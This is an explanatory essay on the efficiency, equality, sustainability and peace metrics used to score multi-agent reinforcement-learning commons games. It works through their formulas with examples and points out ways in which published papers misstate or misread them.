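# Measuring Commons Depletion: Efficiency, Equality, Sustainability and Peace in Multi-Agent Outcomes

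## Shared resources, depletion and the games that model them

Commons depletion occurs when several users of a renewable resource together harvest so much that the remaining stock regrows slowly or not at all. Economists have long studied it in fisheries, pastures and groundwater basins. More recently, it has also become a test case in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a small harvesting game and proposed four measures of how a group fares in it: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. The meaning of a score on any of these measures depends on the rules of the game.

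### Common-pool resources

A common-pool resource is hard to exclude people from, and each unit someone takes leaves less for others. A fenced orchard doesn't qualify because the fence keeps people out, nor does a radio broadcast, because one person listening leaves no less for others. Perolat and colleagues list fisheries, pastures, irrigation systems and access to geosynchronous orbit as examples. In *Reformulating the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom includes water, timber, fodder and computer-processing units among the things people draw from such resources.

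Renewable resources have a stock and a flow. In a fishery, the stock is the fish in the water, and the flow is what breeding adds to it each season. Users can harvest the flow indefinitely. But the size of the flow depends on the stock, so a harvest that reduces the stock also reduces later harvests.

Suppose that N users share a resource, that one more unit is worth g to whoever takes it, and that taking it reduces the value of the group's future harvests by c. If that loss is shared evenly, the taker bears only c/N. Taking the unit therefore benefits the individual but harms the group whenever c is between g and N × g. With ten users, g = 1 and c = 4, a user who takes a unit gains 1 and loses 0.4 in future harvests. If all ten users each take a unit, each gains 1 and loses 4.

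A user who takes less does not benefit from doing so, because they still bear a share of the depletion that everyone else causes. Overuse by everyone is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which no user can do better by changing only their own behavior, even if they understand the problem.

This is a problem of *appropriation*, which concerns how users divide what the resource yields, and each user is tempted to take too much. *Provision* concerns who maintains the stock. An irrigation canal raises both problems, since farmers draw water from it and somebody has to clear out the silt. Provision reverses how the burden and the benefit are shared. A farmer who clears the silt does all the work but receives 1/N of the benefit, and so is tempted to leave the work to others.

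The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the pessimistic prediction in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". He argued that users who follow their own interest will ruin what they share unless they accept some form of mutual coercion. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the revised text of her 2009 Nobel lecture, Ostrom reports that isolated, anonymous people in laboratory experiments do overharvest. But letting them talk reduces the overharvesting and raises their joint payoffs, which standard theory does not predict. She also cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world, which challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do. Ruin is therefore only one possible outcome, and it depends heavily on the circumstances. The learning agents of Perolat and colleagues are closer to the isolated laboratory subjects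 than to Nepalese farmers, since they cannot bargain or appeal to an official.

### Markov games and independent learners

The arithmetic above treats taking from a shared resource as a single decision, but a fisher makes thousands of small decisions, sees only part of the water, and learns of the damage much later. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) argues that cooperation is therefore a property of a whole course of behaviour rather than any one act. It replaces the payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma with a Markov game.

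A Markov game proceeds in steps. At each step the world is in some state and every agent chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the games described here the state is a grid map with agents and apples on it. The actions are moving, turning, standing still and firing a beam, and an apple is worth a reward of 1. An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. An *episode* is one play of the game from the starting map to the reset, usually 1,000 steps. An agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards over the episode:

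$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i^t$$

Here r_i^t is the reward of agent i at step t and T is the length of the episode.

Under *independent learning*, each agent adjusts its policy from its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It does not model how the others learn, although their learning keeps changing its environment. In Perolat and colleagues' study, the agents discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01. The return that an observer adds up afterwards is not discounted, so it differs somewhat from the quantity the agents learn to maximise.

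A *sequential social dilemma* is a game played over many time steps in which agents gain individually by acting in ways that leave the group worse off. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave a precise definition for any number of players in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They divide policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compare average payoffs as the number of cooperators changes. Universal cooperation must pay more than universal defection, and more than cooperating alone among defectors. Defecting must also pay more than cooperating when few others cooperate (called fear), when many others do (called greed), or both.

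These games have too many states for anyone to work out the payoffs by hand, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them by training agents under altered rules. In their harvesting game, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, their game about a polluted river, they removed some agents' ability to clean. The conditions held in both games. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the same sort of diagram to check the games in *SocialJax*, a much faster implementation of games of this kind.

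### The commons game

Perolat and colleagues modelled their commons game on experiments in which people steer figures around a screen and harvest a resource that regrows. The uncollected apples are the stock and the regrowth is the flow. At every step, an empty apple site regrows its apple with a probability that depends on L, the number of apples within radius 2 of the site:

$$p(L) = \begin{cases} 0 & L = 0 \\ 0.01 & L = 1 \text{ or } 2 \\ 0.05 & L = 3 \text{ or } 4 \\ 0.1 & L > 4 \end{cases}$$

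On average, an apple regrows at an empty site after 10 steps when many apples are nearby, and after 100 steps when there are only one or two.

Five apple sites in the shape of a plus sign, far from any others, illustrate how this affects a harvest. Every site lies within radius 2 of every other, so all the empty sites have the same chance of regrowing an apple.

| Apples left | Empty sites | Chance per empty site | Expected new apples per step |
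|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A full patch produces nothing because it has no room for another apple. It is most productive after two picks, when three apples remain. An agent that leaves those three and takes each new apple as it appears collects about 100 apples over a 1,000-step episode, compared with five for an agent that strips the patch immediately.

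The third pick can benefit the agent that makes it while reducing the group's total harvest. It gives that agent one apple now but cuts the expected flow from 0.10 to 0.03 apples per step. If everyone then leaves the patch alone, it takes about 34 steps on average to return to three apples. A patch held at three would have yielded about 3.4 apples in that time, so in the terms used earlier, g is 1 and c is about 3.4. An agent that has the patch to itself therefore loses more than it gains from the third pick. When four or more agents share the patch equally, each bears a loss of less than 0.9 of an apple, so whoever makes the pick has a net gain.

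The patch can recover slowly from a single apple, but not once that apple is picked. Apples regrow only within radius 2 of another apple, so if none remains in range, every site in the empty patch has a regrowth probability of zero until the episode ends and the reset restores the apples. An apple just outside the patch, but within radius 2 of one of its empty sites, gives that site a 0.01 chance of regrowth per step and may in time reseed the rest. Hughes and colleagues point out that a sustainable policy must therefore spare the apples that link one patch to the next.

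Depletion depends on the number of harvesters as well as their habits. Perolat and colleagues designed their large map so that a single agent cannot remove all the apples, but several agents harvesting at once can do so fairly easily.

Other studies change the game's rules, and some change its name. In the version that Hughes and colleagues call Harvest, the regrowth probabilities are 0, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05 for zero, one, two, and three or more nearby apples. The five-site patch then yields 0.06 apples per step with two apples left, double the original figure, and 0.02 with one left, half the original. Guo and colleagues call the game Commons Harvest and supply three maps. The first is open, the second puts the apples in two rooms that each have a single entrance one agent can defend, and the third gives each room two entrances, so it needs two defenders. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving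 via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses the name Gathering for the commons game, in which apples regrow faster the more apples are nearby, although Gathering is also the name of a separate game with different rules.

### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues introduced Gathering as a two-player game in which an apple regrows a set number of steps after an agent takes it, regardless of how many apples remain nearby. They varied this delay to make apples scarce or plentiful. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write the agents' policies as programs and fixed the delay at 25 steps, on a map with ten agents and about 120 apple sites.

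Because of the timer, regrowth doesn't depend on how many apples are left. Agents can strip the map bare and find it full again 25 steps later. Each site yields at most one apple per 25 steps, so the group can collect at most about 4.8 apples per step, and it gets closest to that limit by picking every apple as soon as it appears. Holding back prevents depletion in the commons game, but here it only reduces the harvest.

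Gathering is a dilemma because an agent can use its beam to knock out rivals and have the apples to itself for a while, though aiming takes time. Leibo and colleagues found that their learners became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or where a hit removed a rival for longer, and less so where apples were plentiful. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a second study of policies written by language models, classes Gathering as a common-pool resource game. This is partly justified, since an apple that one agent takes is temporarily lost to the others. But the game cannot model depletion, so a low sustainability value cannot mean that the agents destroyed the stock.

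### Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues introduced Cleanup, a game of provision. Apples grow in an orchard fed by a river in another part of the map. At each step, waste enters the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and at saturation none grow. Every episode begins at saturation, so there are no apples to eat until an agent cleans away some of the waste.

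To clean, an agent goes to the river and fires a cleaning beam, while the others can stay in the orchard and collect the apples that its work makes possible. In the original game, the cleaner loses only the time it could have spent collecting apples. Gallego's version also subtracts 1, the value of one apple, from the cleaner's reward for each firing. If one firing lets three more apples grow and ten agents share them equally, the group's total reward rises by 2, but the cleaner's own reward falls by 0.7. An agent that cleans for most of an episode can finish with a negative return, which only fines could cause in the original game.

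Growth can stop in Cleanup, as it does in an empty patch of the commons game, but in Cleanup the agents can always restart it by cleaning. The group fails when no agent is willing to clean or when too many do.

In both of Gallego's studies, every agent runs the same program, though the program can give different agents different jobs. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* concedes that having one author for all the agents turns the question of whether each will find it worthwhile to clean into a scheduling problem. Good results under this arrangement are weak evidence about whether separately learning, self-interested agents would cooperate.

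### What a hit does

Tagging means hitting another agent with a beam that removes it from the game for a fixed number of steps. All three games have a beam, but in the versions used by Hughes and colleagues, it fines the agent it hits instead of removing it.

| Game and version | Hits needed | Cost to the shooter | Penalty to the target | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, 2017 | 2 | none | none | varied by experiment |
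| Commons game, 2017 | 1 | none | none | 25 steps |
| Harvest and Cleanup, 2018 | 1 | 1 if the beam hits | 50 | none |
| Gathering, 2026 | 2 | none | none | 25 steps |
| Cleanup, 2026 | 1 | 1 per firing | 50 | 25 steps |

Even where the table shows no reward deducted, the shooter loses the apples it could have picked while chasing and aiming, and the target loses those it would have picked while away. Perolat and colleagues preferred this design to the fines used in laboratory experiments because it acts within the game and not just on the scores. It also gives the stock more time to regrow, since an agent removed from the commons game for 25 steps takes no apples during that time. A fine helps the stock only if the target changes its behaviour. It also takes a large amount from the group's total reward. A single hit in Gallego's Cleanup lowers that total by 51, the value of 51 apples, and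 the group also loses 25 steps of one agent's work.

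## Efficiency and equality: how much is collected and by whom

Efficiency measures how much reward the group earned over an episode, and equality measures how evenly the agents shared it. Both depend only on the agents' returns and the length of the episode, so the timing of the harvest does not affect either.

### Efficiency

Perolat and colleagues also call efficiency the utilitarian metric, after the moral theory that judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's welfare. To compute it, add up the returns of all N agents and divide by the number of time steps, T:

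$$U = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i}{T}$$

Their full definition takes the expected value of this quantity, which in practice means averaging it over many episodes. Their prose describes U as an average over players, but their formula sums the players' returns without dividing by N. In their experiments with twelve agents, dividing by N would make every value twelve times smaller. Both of Gallego's studies follow the formula, as do the examples below.

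The mean return per agent uses the same sum, divided by N instead of T. Each number therefore gives the other:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i = U \times \frac{T}{N}$$

Gallego's Cleanup has ten agents and 1,000 steps, so the mean return is always 100 times U. A U of 2.75 means the agents averaged 275 each. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego compares language models that receive only the mean return with others that also receive all four measures. Since U is the mean return on a different scale, the second group gets only three new numbers.

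The conversion factor changes with the size of the group, so U is a poor basis for comparing individual collection across experiments with different numbers of agents. In that study, policies that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for Gathering reached a U of 4.59 with ten agents. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, where Gallego used four agents, the same model's best average was 2.49. The ten agents collected more in total but averaged 459 apples each, compared with about 620 each for the four.

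U has no fixed maximum, although the name "efficiency" suggests a fraction of what was possible. In ten-agent Gathering, the maximum is 4.8 apples per step, so a U of 4.59 is about 96% of it. The maximum in the commons game is much harder to work out because regrowth depends on the harvest itself, so U is mainly useful there for comparing policies on the same map.

U also measures reward, which is not always the same as the number of apples collected. The two are the same in the original commons game, where apples are the only source of reward. In Gallego's Cleanup, firing the cleaning beam reduces reward, so a group that picks 3,000 apples and fires the beam 1,000 times has a U of 2.0. But the prompt in Gallego's first study describes efficiency to the language model as the "collective apple collection rate across all agents". A collection rate cannot be negative, yet the first Cleanup policies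 from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average U of −1.01.

### Equality and the Gini coefficient

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, G, which economists use to measure inequality of income and wealth:

$$E = 1 - G, \qquad G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_{k} R_k}$$

The indices i, j and k each run over all N agents. The numerator is the sum of the absolute differences in return between agents, with each pair counted twice, once in each order. Dividing this sum by N² gives the average gap between two agents drawn at random with replacement. The Gini coefficient is that average gap divided by twice the mean return. A coefficient of 0.3, for example, means that the average gap is 60% of the mean return.

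Three invented episodes each have four agents and last 1,000 steps. In episode A, each agent collects 100 apples at a steady rate. In episode B, each agent collects 50 apples in the first 250 steps and none afterwards. In episode C, one agent collects 340 apples and the other three collect 20 each, all at a steady rate.

| Episode | Returns | Mean return | U | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0.4 | 1 |
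| B | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 340, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In episode C, the top agent has 320 apples more than each of the other three, who have equal amounts. The differences add up to 2 × 3 × 320 = 1,920 when each pair is counted twice. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 400 = 3,200, so the Gini coefficient is 0.6 and E is 0.4.

Episodes A and C have the same U because the agents collected 400 apples in both. Episodes A and B have the same E because E depends only on each agent's share of the total, so halving every return leaves it unchanged. Together, U and E distinguish all three episodes, but they do not show why the agents in B collected less. Four slow agents who each picked 50 apples over the full 1,000 steps would also have a U of 0.2 and an E of 1. The sustainability measure distinguishes that case from B.

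E can also rise when nobody gains. Suppose the top agent in episode C lost 320 apples and no other agent received them. All four agents would then have 20, and E would rise from 0.4 to 1. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. The loss would show up in U, which would fall from 0.4 to 0.08, so there is good reason to read E alongside U.

As long as no agent has a negative return and at least one has a positive return, E lies between 1/N and 1. It equals 1 when all the returns are the same. For the lower limit, note that the difference between two non-negative returns cannot exceed their sum. If every difference were that large, each agent's return would appear 2(N − 1) times at the top of the fraction. The Gini coefficient is therefore at most

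$$\frac{2(N-1)\sum_i R_i}{2N\sum_i R_i} = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

and E is at least 1/N. It reaches that limit when one agent takes everything.

This lower limit depends on group size. If one agent takes everything, E is 0.25 in a group of four and 0.1 in a group of ten. An E of 0.4, as in episode C, is therefore closer to the worst possible result for four agents than it would be for ten.

Very different outcomes can share the same U and E. If four agents finish with 600, 600, 0 and 0 apples, U is 1.2 and E is 0.5. Both values are the same if the agents finish with 900, 100, 100 and 100. The worst-off agent gets nothing in the first case and 100 apples in the second, so the lowest return has to be reported separately. Equal returns can also hide unequal work, for instance when one agent does all the cleaning.

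The order of averaging also affects E. Suppose two agents play two episodes, and each takes all 100 apples in one of them. E is 0.5 in both episodes, so its average is 0.5. But each agent averages 50 apples per episode, and computing E from those averages gives 1. The first value measures fairness within an episode, and the second measures fairness over the long run. Perolat and colleagues include an expected value in their formulas for the other three measures but not for E, so they don't specify which order to use. For U, the order makes no difference as long as every episode has the same length.

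### When some agents lose reward

In the original commons game and in Gathering, rewards are never negative, so no agent can finish below zero. The Gini coefficient suits such returns. Fines and reward deductions for cleaning can make returns negative, and the equality measure E then has no lower limit.

Suppose ten agents play Cleanup. Seven mostly harvest and each finish at +60, while three mostly clean and each finish at −100. The group's total is 420 − 300 = 120. There are 21 pairs of one harvester and one cleaner, each with a gap of 160, so the numerator of the Gini coefficient is 2 × 21 × 160 = 6,720. The denominator is 2 × 10 × 120 = 2,400. The Gini coefficient is therefore 2.8, and E is 1 − 2.8 = −1.8.

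Adding 50 to every agent's return gives the harvesters 110 and the cleaners −50. The gaps are the same, but the total has risen to 620 and E is 0.46. If everyone receives another 50, the cleaners finish at zero and E is 0.7.

The gaps between agents are unchanged, and E has risen by 2.5 only because the total in the denominator has changed. Measuring gaps relative to the total is reasonable when all returns are positive, since a gap of 50 apples matters more to agents who average 60 than to agents who average 600. But when gains and losses cancel out, the total can be small even though the agents have gained and lost a great deal, which makes the gaps look very large by comparison.

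The average gap between two randomly drawn agents avoids this problem. It is 67.2 in all three versions of the example. However, it depends on the scale of the rewards, so it would double if every return doubled.

The same effect appears in published results. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* reports how Gemini's Cleanup policies changed after a second AI system revised the prompts and code used to produce them, with the aim of raising U. Average E rose from 0.17 to 0.55, but most of this rise seems to come from the larger total. The mean return rose from 193 to 320, while the average gap between agents, estimated from the paper's averages for U and E, shrank only from about 320 to about 290. The average return of the worst-off agent fell from −159 to −211. The gap estimates are rough because they come from averages over several runs.

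If the group's total return is positive and E is below 1/N, as any negative E is, at least one agent must have finished with a negative return. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego also tested GEPA, an automatic method that improves the language model's prompt instead of revising the policy's code. GEPA's Cleanup policies had an average U of 0.77 and an average E of −1.75. Gallego interprets this as free-riding, where some agents harvested while others lost reward by cleaning. That is plausible, but fines could also produce a negative E, since one fine lowers the target's return by as much as firing the cleaning beam 50 times would.

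A single extreme value can also dominate an average of E. Claude's first Cleanup policies had an average E of −3.06, with individual values from −15.9 to 1.00. In an average of fifteen evaluations, replacing one value of 1 with −15.9 lowers the result by more than 1.1, which is more than the entire range of E when no return is negative.

The language model's prompt in that study describes an equality of 1.0 as "perfectly equal" and a negative value as "highly unequal", but does not explain that E also depends on the total. The model may therefore treat a fall in E from 0.46 to −1.8 as a widening gap between the agents' returns, when in fact every agent has lost the same amount.

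### When the group as a whole loses reward

The formula gives even stranger results once losses exceed gains. The table below keeps the seven harvesters at +60 and varies the return of the three cleaners.

| Return of each cleaner | Group total | E |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 120 | −1.8 |
| −130 | 30 | −12.3 |
| −139 | 3 | −138.3 |
| −140 | 0 | undefined |
| −141 | −3 | 141.7 |
| −200 | −180 | 4.0 |

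As the total approaches zero from above, E falls without limit. At zero, E is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Just below zero, E jumps to a large positive number. A drop of only 2 per cleaner, from −139 to −141, changes E from −138.3 to 141.7.

When the total is negative, the fraction's denominator is negative, so subtracting the fraction increases E. Any difference between the agents then raises E above 1, and for a given total, larger gaps raise it further. Reading higher values as greater equality would therefore rank these outcomes in the wrong order.

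The formulas in Gallego's two papers have no special rule for a negative total, but the reported results do not quite match them. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, no reported E exceeds 1.00, even though several values of U are negative. The clearest case is a simple reinforcement learner that Gallego used as a baseline in Cleanup. Its U ranged from −0.28 to −0.06, so the total was always negative and the formula should have given an E of at least 1 every time. The reported values range from −0.37 to 1.00, with an average of 0.20. The software may handle negative totals differently, for example by dividing by their absolute value, or each end of the range may itself be an average over several episodes, some with positive totals. The published figures fit either explanation, so values of E that accompany a negative U are best left out of comparisons.

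If all the agents lose the same amount, E is exactly 1 because there are no gaps between them. The formula is working as intended, but the result is easy to misread. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* describes a run in which Claude wrote the policies and GEPA was supposed to raise the lowest return. Every agent cleaned and none ate, which gave a U of −2.87 and an E of 1.00. Gallego's reported averages imply that the other run under the same conditions had an E of only about 0.54. Yet its U was 1.60, and its worst-off agent finished at +6.

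A more extreme example comes from Gemma 4 26B, a smaller Google model tested in the same study by Gallego. Its initial Cleanup policy had a U of −10.0, an E of 1.00 and a lowest return of −1,000. With ten agents and 1,000 steps, a U of −10.0 means that the mean return was also −1,000, so every agent must have had a return of −1,000. An agent would get this return if it fired the cleaning beam at every step and never picked an apple.

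According to a footnote in the paper, E is 1.00 because all the agents received near-zero reward. That explanation is wrong for Cleanup, where each agent lost the equivalent of 1,000 apples. The footnote also covers Gemma's initial policy in Gathering, where it is correct because the agents collected nothing. E is undefined there, since its numerator and denominator are both zero, so the reported 1.00 presumably comes from a convention in the software.

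After the second AI system revised the prompts and code to raise efficiency, Gemma's Cleanup policy reached a U of 0.87, and its worst-off agent finished at −371. Every agent was therefore at least 629 better off than under the initial policy, but E fell from 1.00 to −1.11.

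## Sustainability and peace: when it is collected and who is shut out

Sustainability measures how late in an episode agents collect reward, on average, and peace measures how many agents are in the game at a typical step. Neither formula depends on how much the agents collect, so both add information that efficiency and equality leave out.

### Sustainability

Perolat and colleagues compute sustainability in two stages. For each agent, take the time steps at which it received a positive reward and average them. Then average the results over all N agents:

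$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r_t^i > 0\right]$$

An agent that picks apples at steps 10, 20 and 90 has a t^i of 40. Only steps with a positive reward count, so an agent in Cleanup that fires its cleaning beam 500 times and then picks a single apple at step 900 has a t^i of 900.

In episode A, four agents each collect 100 apples at a steady rate over 1,000 steps, and S is about 500. In episode B, they each collect 50 apples in the first 250 steps and none afterwards, and S is about 125. In episode C, one agent takes 340 apples and the others take 20 each, but all four collect steadily, so S is again about 500.

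Four slow agents who each pick 50 apples over the full 1,000 steps have the same U and E as B, but their S is about 500. The agents in B stopped early, and in the commons game agents usually stop early because no apples are left.

In episode D, each agent collects 50 apples in the last 250 steps and none before. S is about 875, the highest of any episode, yet the group collects only 200 apples, the same as in B.

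Leaving apples for later only helps if the stock needs time to recover. The commons game starts with full patches, which grow nothing, so agents that wait 750 steps before their first pick give up 750 steps of regrowth. Published descriptions of S tend to miss this. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes S as capturing the sacrifice of immediate reward for the group's long-term reward, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) interprets a higher value as agents leaving apples for later. Both descriptions fit a rise from 125 towards 500, but they are misleading above 500.

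Steady collection gives an S of about T/2, where T is the length of the episode. A value far below T/2 means the agents collected most of their apples early. A value far above it means they started late, perhaps because they could not find the apples, rivals kept knocking them out at the start, or, in Cleanup, nobody had cleaned the river.

However, an S near T/2 does not prove that collection was steady. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes S as a measure of how evenly rewards are spread over time, but S is an average and does not measure spread. If each agent picks 25 apples in the first 50 steps and 25 in the last 50, S is about 500, even though nobody collects anything in the 900 steps between.

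### Agents that collect nothing

An agent that never receives a positive reward has no steps to average, so its t^i is undefined, and so is S. Suppose two of four agents collect apples steadily throughout the episode and the other two never collect any. Leaving out the idle agents gives an S of 500. Counting them as zero gives 250, the same as if all four had collected steadily until step 500 and then run out of apples.

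A group can fail by leaving some of its members idle. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in the commons game, where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. They used Hughes and colleagues' inequity aversion method, which reduces an agent's reward when it earns less or more than the others. The low earners fell behind through no fault of their own, incurred heavy penalties and stopped moving. The high earners collected the remaining apples and had a high S. Demir and colleagues reported S separately for the two types of agent, which shows whose harvest was sustained. A single S that left out the idle agents would have been just as high and hidden the failure.

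### Timing and stock

S measures when agents eat, not how many apples are left. In the commons game, an agent that has the five-site patch to itself takes two apples at the start and then picks each new apple as it appears, about 100 in all. Its S is about 491, slightly below 500 because of the two early picks, and three apples remain at the end. If the agent also eats those three apples in the final three steps, S rises to about 505 even though the patch ends up empty.

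Eating the last apples at the end of a game that resets is sensible, since they would be worth nothing to the agent afterwards. Taking the last fish at the end of the season would ruin a fishery that has to last another year, but it would still raise the sustainability score, S.

A study can measure the stock directly. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), in which language-model agents share a renewable resource, defines survival time as the longest period for which the stock stays above a threshold. It also reports the share of runs that survive for the maximum of 12 time units.

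In Gathering, the timing of collection is completely independent of the stock, because apples return on a timer. Three entries in Gallego's results for the ten-agent version have almost the same sustainability (S).

| Policy in Gathering | U | S |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reinforcement learner (Q-learning) | 0.77 | 508 |
| Hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 490 |
| Best program written by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.59 | 503 |

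Gemini's program collected six times as much as the reinforcement learner, but the learner has the highest S of the three. Both picked apples throughout the episode, the learner slowly and Gemini's program quickly. Any group that keeps a constant pace will have an S of about 500 in this game.

Claude's first programs for Gathering had an average S of 299, with individual values as low as 180. Depletion cannot explain this, so their agents must have slowed down for some other reason, perhaps because they got stuck or spent more time fighting. Gallego's prompt, however, describes sustainability to the language model as "long-term apple availability" and as a measure of whether the agents preserve resources. A model that takes this literally might write agents that hold back, which in Gathering can only reduce the harvest.

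### Peace

Peace, P, is the average number of agents in the game per time step. If k_t is the number of agents that are tagged out at step t, the definition that Perolat and colleagues give is equivalent to:

$$P = N - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t\right]$$

P is N minus the average number of agents out of the game at any one time. Equivalently, N agents playing for T steps have N × T agent-steps in total, and P is the number of those spent in the game, divided by T.

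Nobody tags anyone in episodes A, B and D, so P is 4 in each. Suppose each of the three poorer agents in episode C spends 300 steps out of the game, in short spells spread over the episode. Together they miss 900 of the group's 4,000 agent-steps, so P is 4 − 0.9 = 3.1.

| Episode | U | E | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 apples each, steadily | 0.4 | 1 | 500 | 4 |
| B: 50 each, in the first 250 steps | 0.2 | 1 | 125 | 4 |
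| C: 340, 20, 20 and 20, steadily, with tagging | 0.4 | 0.4 | 500 | 3.1 |
| D: 50 each, in the last 250 steps | 0.2 | 1 | 875 | 4 |

Only S differs between B and D. E and P both differ between A and C, and together these differences suggest that the richest agent gained its lead by shooting the others.

The timing of the removals can also affect S. If the three poorer agents in C spent the first 300 steps out of the game and collected steadily after that, each would have a t^i of about 650. S would rise from 500 to about 612, even though those agents had only lost the chance to eat earlier.

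Each removal lasts 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so it lowers P by 0.025 unless the episode ends before the agent returns. Episode C therefore involves 36 removals, 12 for each victim. Under these rules, P is always at least N/26, slightly above the minimum of the 0 to N range that Demir and colleagues give. An agent must come back for at least one step before anyone can hit it again, so it can be out for at most 25 of every 26 steps.

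### What the count of removals leaves out

P depends only on the time that agents lose to successful attacks. Shots that miss don't affect it, even if the agents do little but shoot. In Gathering, a single hit doesn't affect it either, because removing an agent takes two. In the 2018 versions of Harvest and Cleanup, the beam fines its target without removing it, so P would equal N however often the agents fined one another.

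P also doesn't measure how the lost time is divided among the agents. In episode C, three agents each miss 300 steps. If one agent missed 900 steps and the others missed none, P would still be 3.1.

P does not identify the attackers either. Demir and colleagues therefore also counted how many rivals each agent hit, and reported both figures for each type of agent. In one experiment they used social value orientation, a method that penalises an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the others' departs from a target. The low earners and the high earners hit others about equally often, but the high earners had a lower P, a difference that a single P for the group would have hidden. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were aiming at the high earners, since knocking them out narrowed the gap in reward.

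An effective threat is even harder to detect. The three poorer agents in episode C are in the game for 700 steps each. At the richest agent's rate of 0.34 apples per step, each would have collected about 238 apples, but each collected 20. Time spent out of the game explains only a small part of this shortfall. The richest agent might also be guarding the best patches, so that the others stay away even when they are free to move.

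Perolat and colleagues observed guarding of this kind when they let only one of twelve agents use the beam. That agent used it to keep the others out of a territory and collected more than they did. If its rivals learned to avoid the territory altogether, it would no longer need to hit anyone, and P would rise to N even though the exclusion was complete. A high P can therefore mean either that agents share the map willingly or that the weaker ones have given up trying to enter part of it.

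Gallego's prompt to the language model gives another description of the measure, that peace "counts agents not involved in attack beam conflicts". An agent that keeps shooting others and is never hit is involved in such conflicts, but the formula counts it as peaceful at every step. If the richest agent in C does all the shooting, it contributes 1 to the P of 3.1, while each of its victims contributes 0.7. The prompt also equates higher values with less aggression. That is usually right when agents shoot and hit at a constant rate, but P also rises if they shoot just as often and miss more.

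### Comparing values across papers

S is measured in time steps, so its meaning depends on the length of the episode. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) uses a version of the commons game that lasts 250 steps. Steady collection there gives an S of about 125, the same value as in episode B, where the agents stopped collecting after a quarter of the episode. The paper uses the usual formula but describes S as the average "number of time steps at which apples are collected", which sounds like a count of successful steps. In episode A that count would be 100 per agent, whereas S is 500.

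Dividing S by T removes the dependence on episode length. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports the average proportion of the episode that had passed when the agents collected each apple, and notes that perfectly uniform collection gives 0.5. But this definition averages over apples, while the 2017 formula averages over agents, so the two can disagree when some agents collect far more than others. Suppose the richest agent in C still collects its 340 apples steadily, but the other three collect all of theirs in the first 100 steps. The 2017 formula gives an S of about 162, or 0.16 of the episode, because three of the four agents finished early. The average over apples is about 0.43, because the steady agent collected 85% of them.

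Papers report P inconsistently, some as a number of agents and others as a fraction. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach et al., 2026) divides agents' total time in the game by N × T instead of T, so its P runs from 0 to 1. The table below gives the value each paper would report if agents spent 22.5% of their time out of the game, as they do in episode C.

| Study | Agents | P with no tagging | P with 22.5% of time lost |
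|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12 | 12 | 9.3 |
| Altmann and colleagues | 12 | 12 | 9.3 |
| Demir and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Gallego, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* | 10 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Caftory and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 0.775 |

In the study by Caftory and colleagues, a P of 0.9 would mean that agents were out for a tenth of the time, which is a fairly calm game. In a twelve-agent study that reports P as a number of agents, the same value would mean that more than eleven were out at a typical step. Dividing the number of agents by N puts the values on the same scale.

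The letter P can also cause confusion. In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues use it for the number of waste cells that the agents clean, which is unrelated to tagging.

Even after conversion, equal values can reflect different amounts of fighting. With removals of 25 steps, a P/N of 0.9 requires at least twice as many hits in Gathering as in the commons game, where one hit removes a player.

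## What the four measures revealed about depletion

Perolat and colleagues introduced the four measures to follow a group of learning agents in the commons game. During training, the group's total reward fell steeply and then recovered. The measures of sustainability and peace help explain both changes. The agents first became so good at harvesting that they emptied the map. Later they began knocking one another out of the game, so fewer agents were harvesting.

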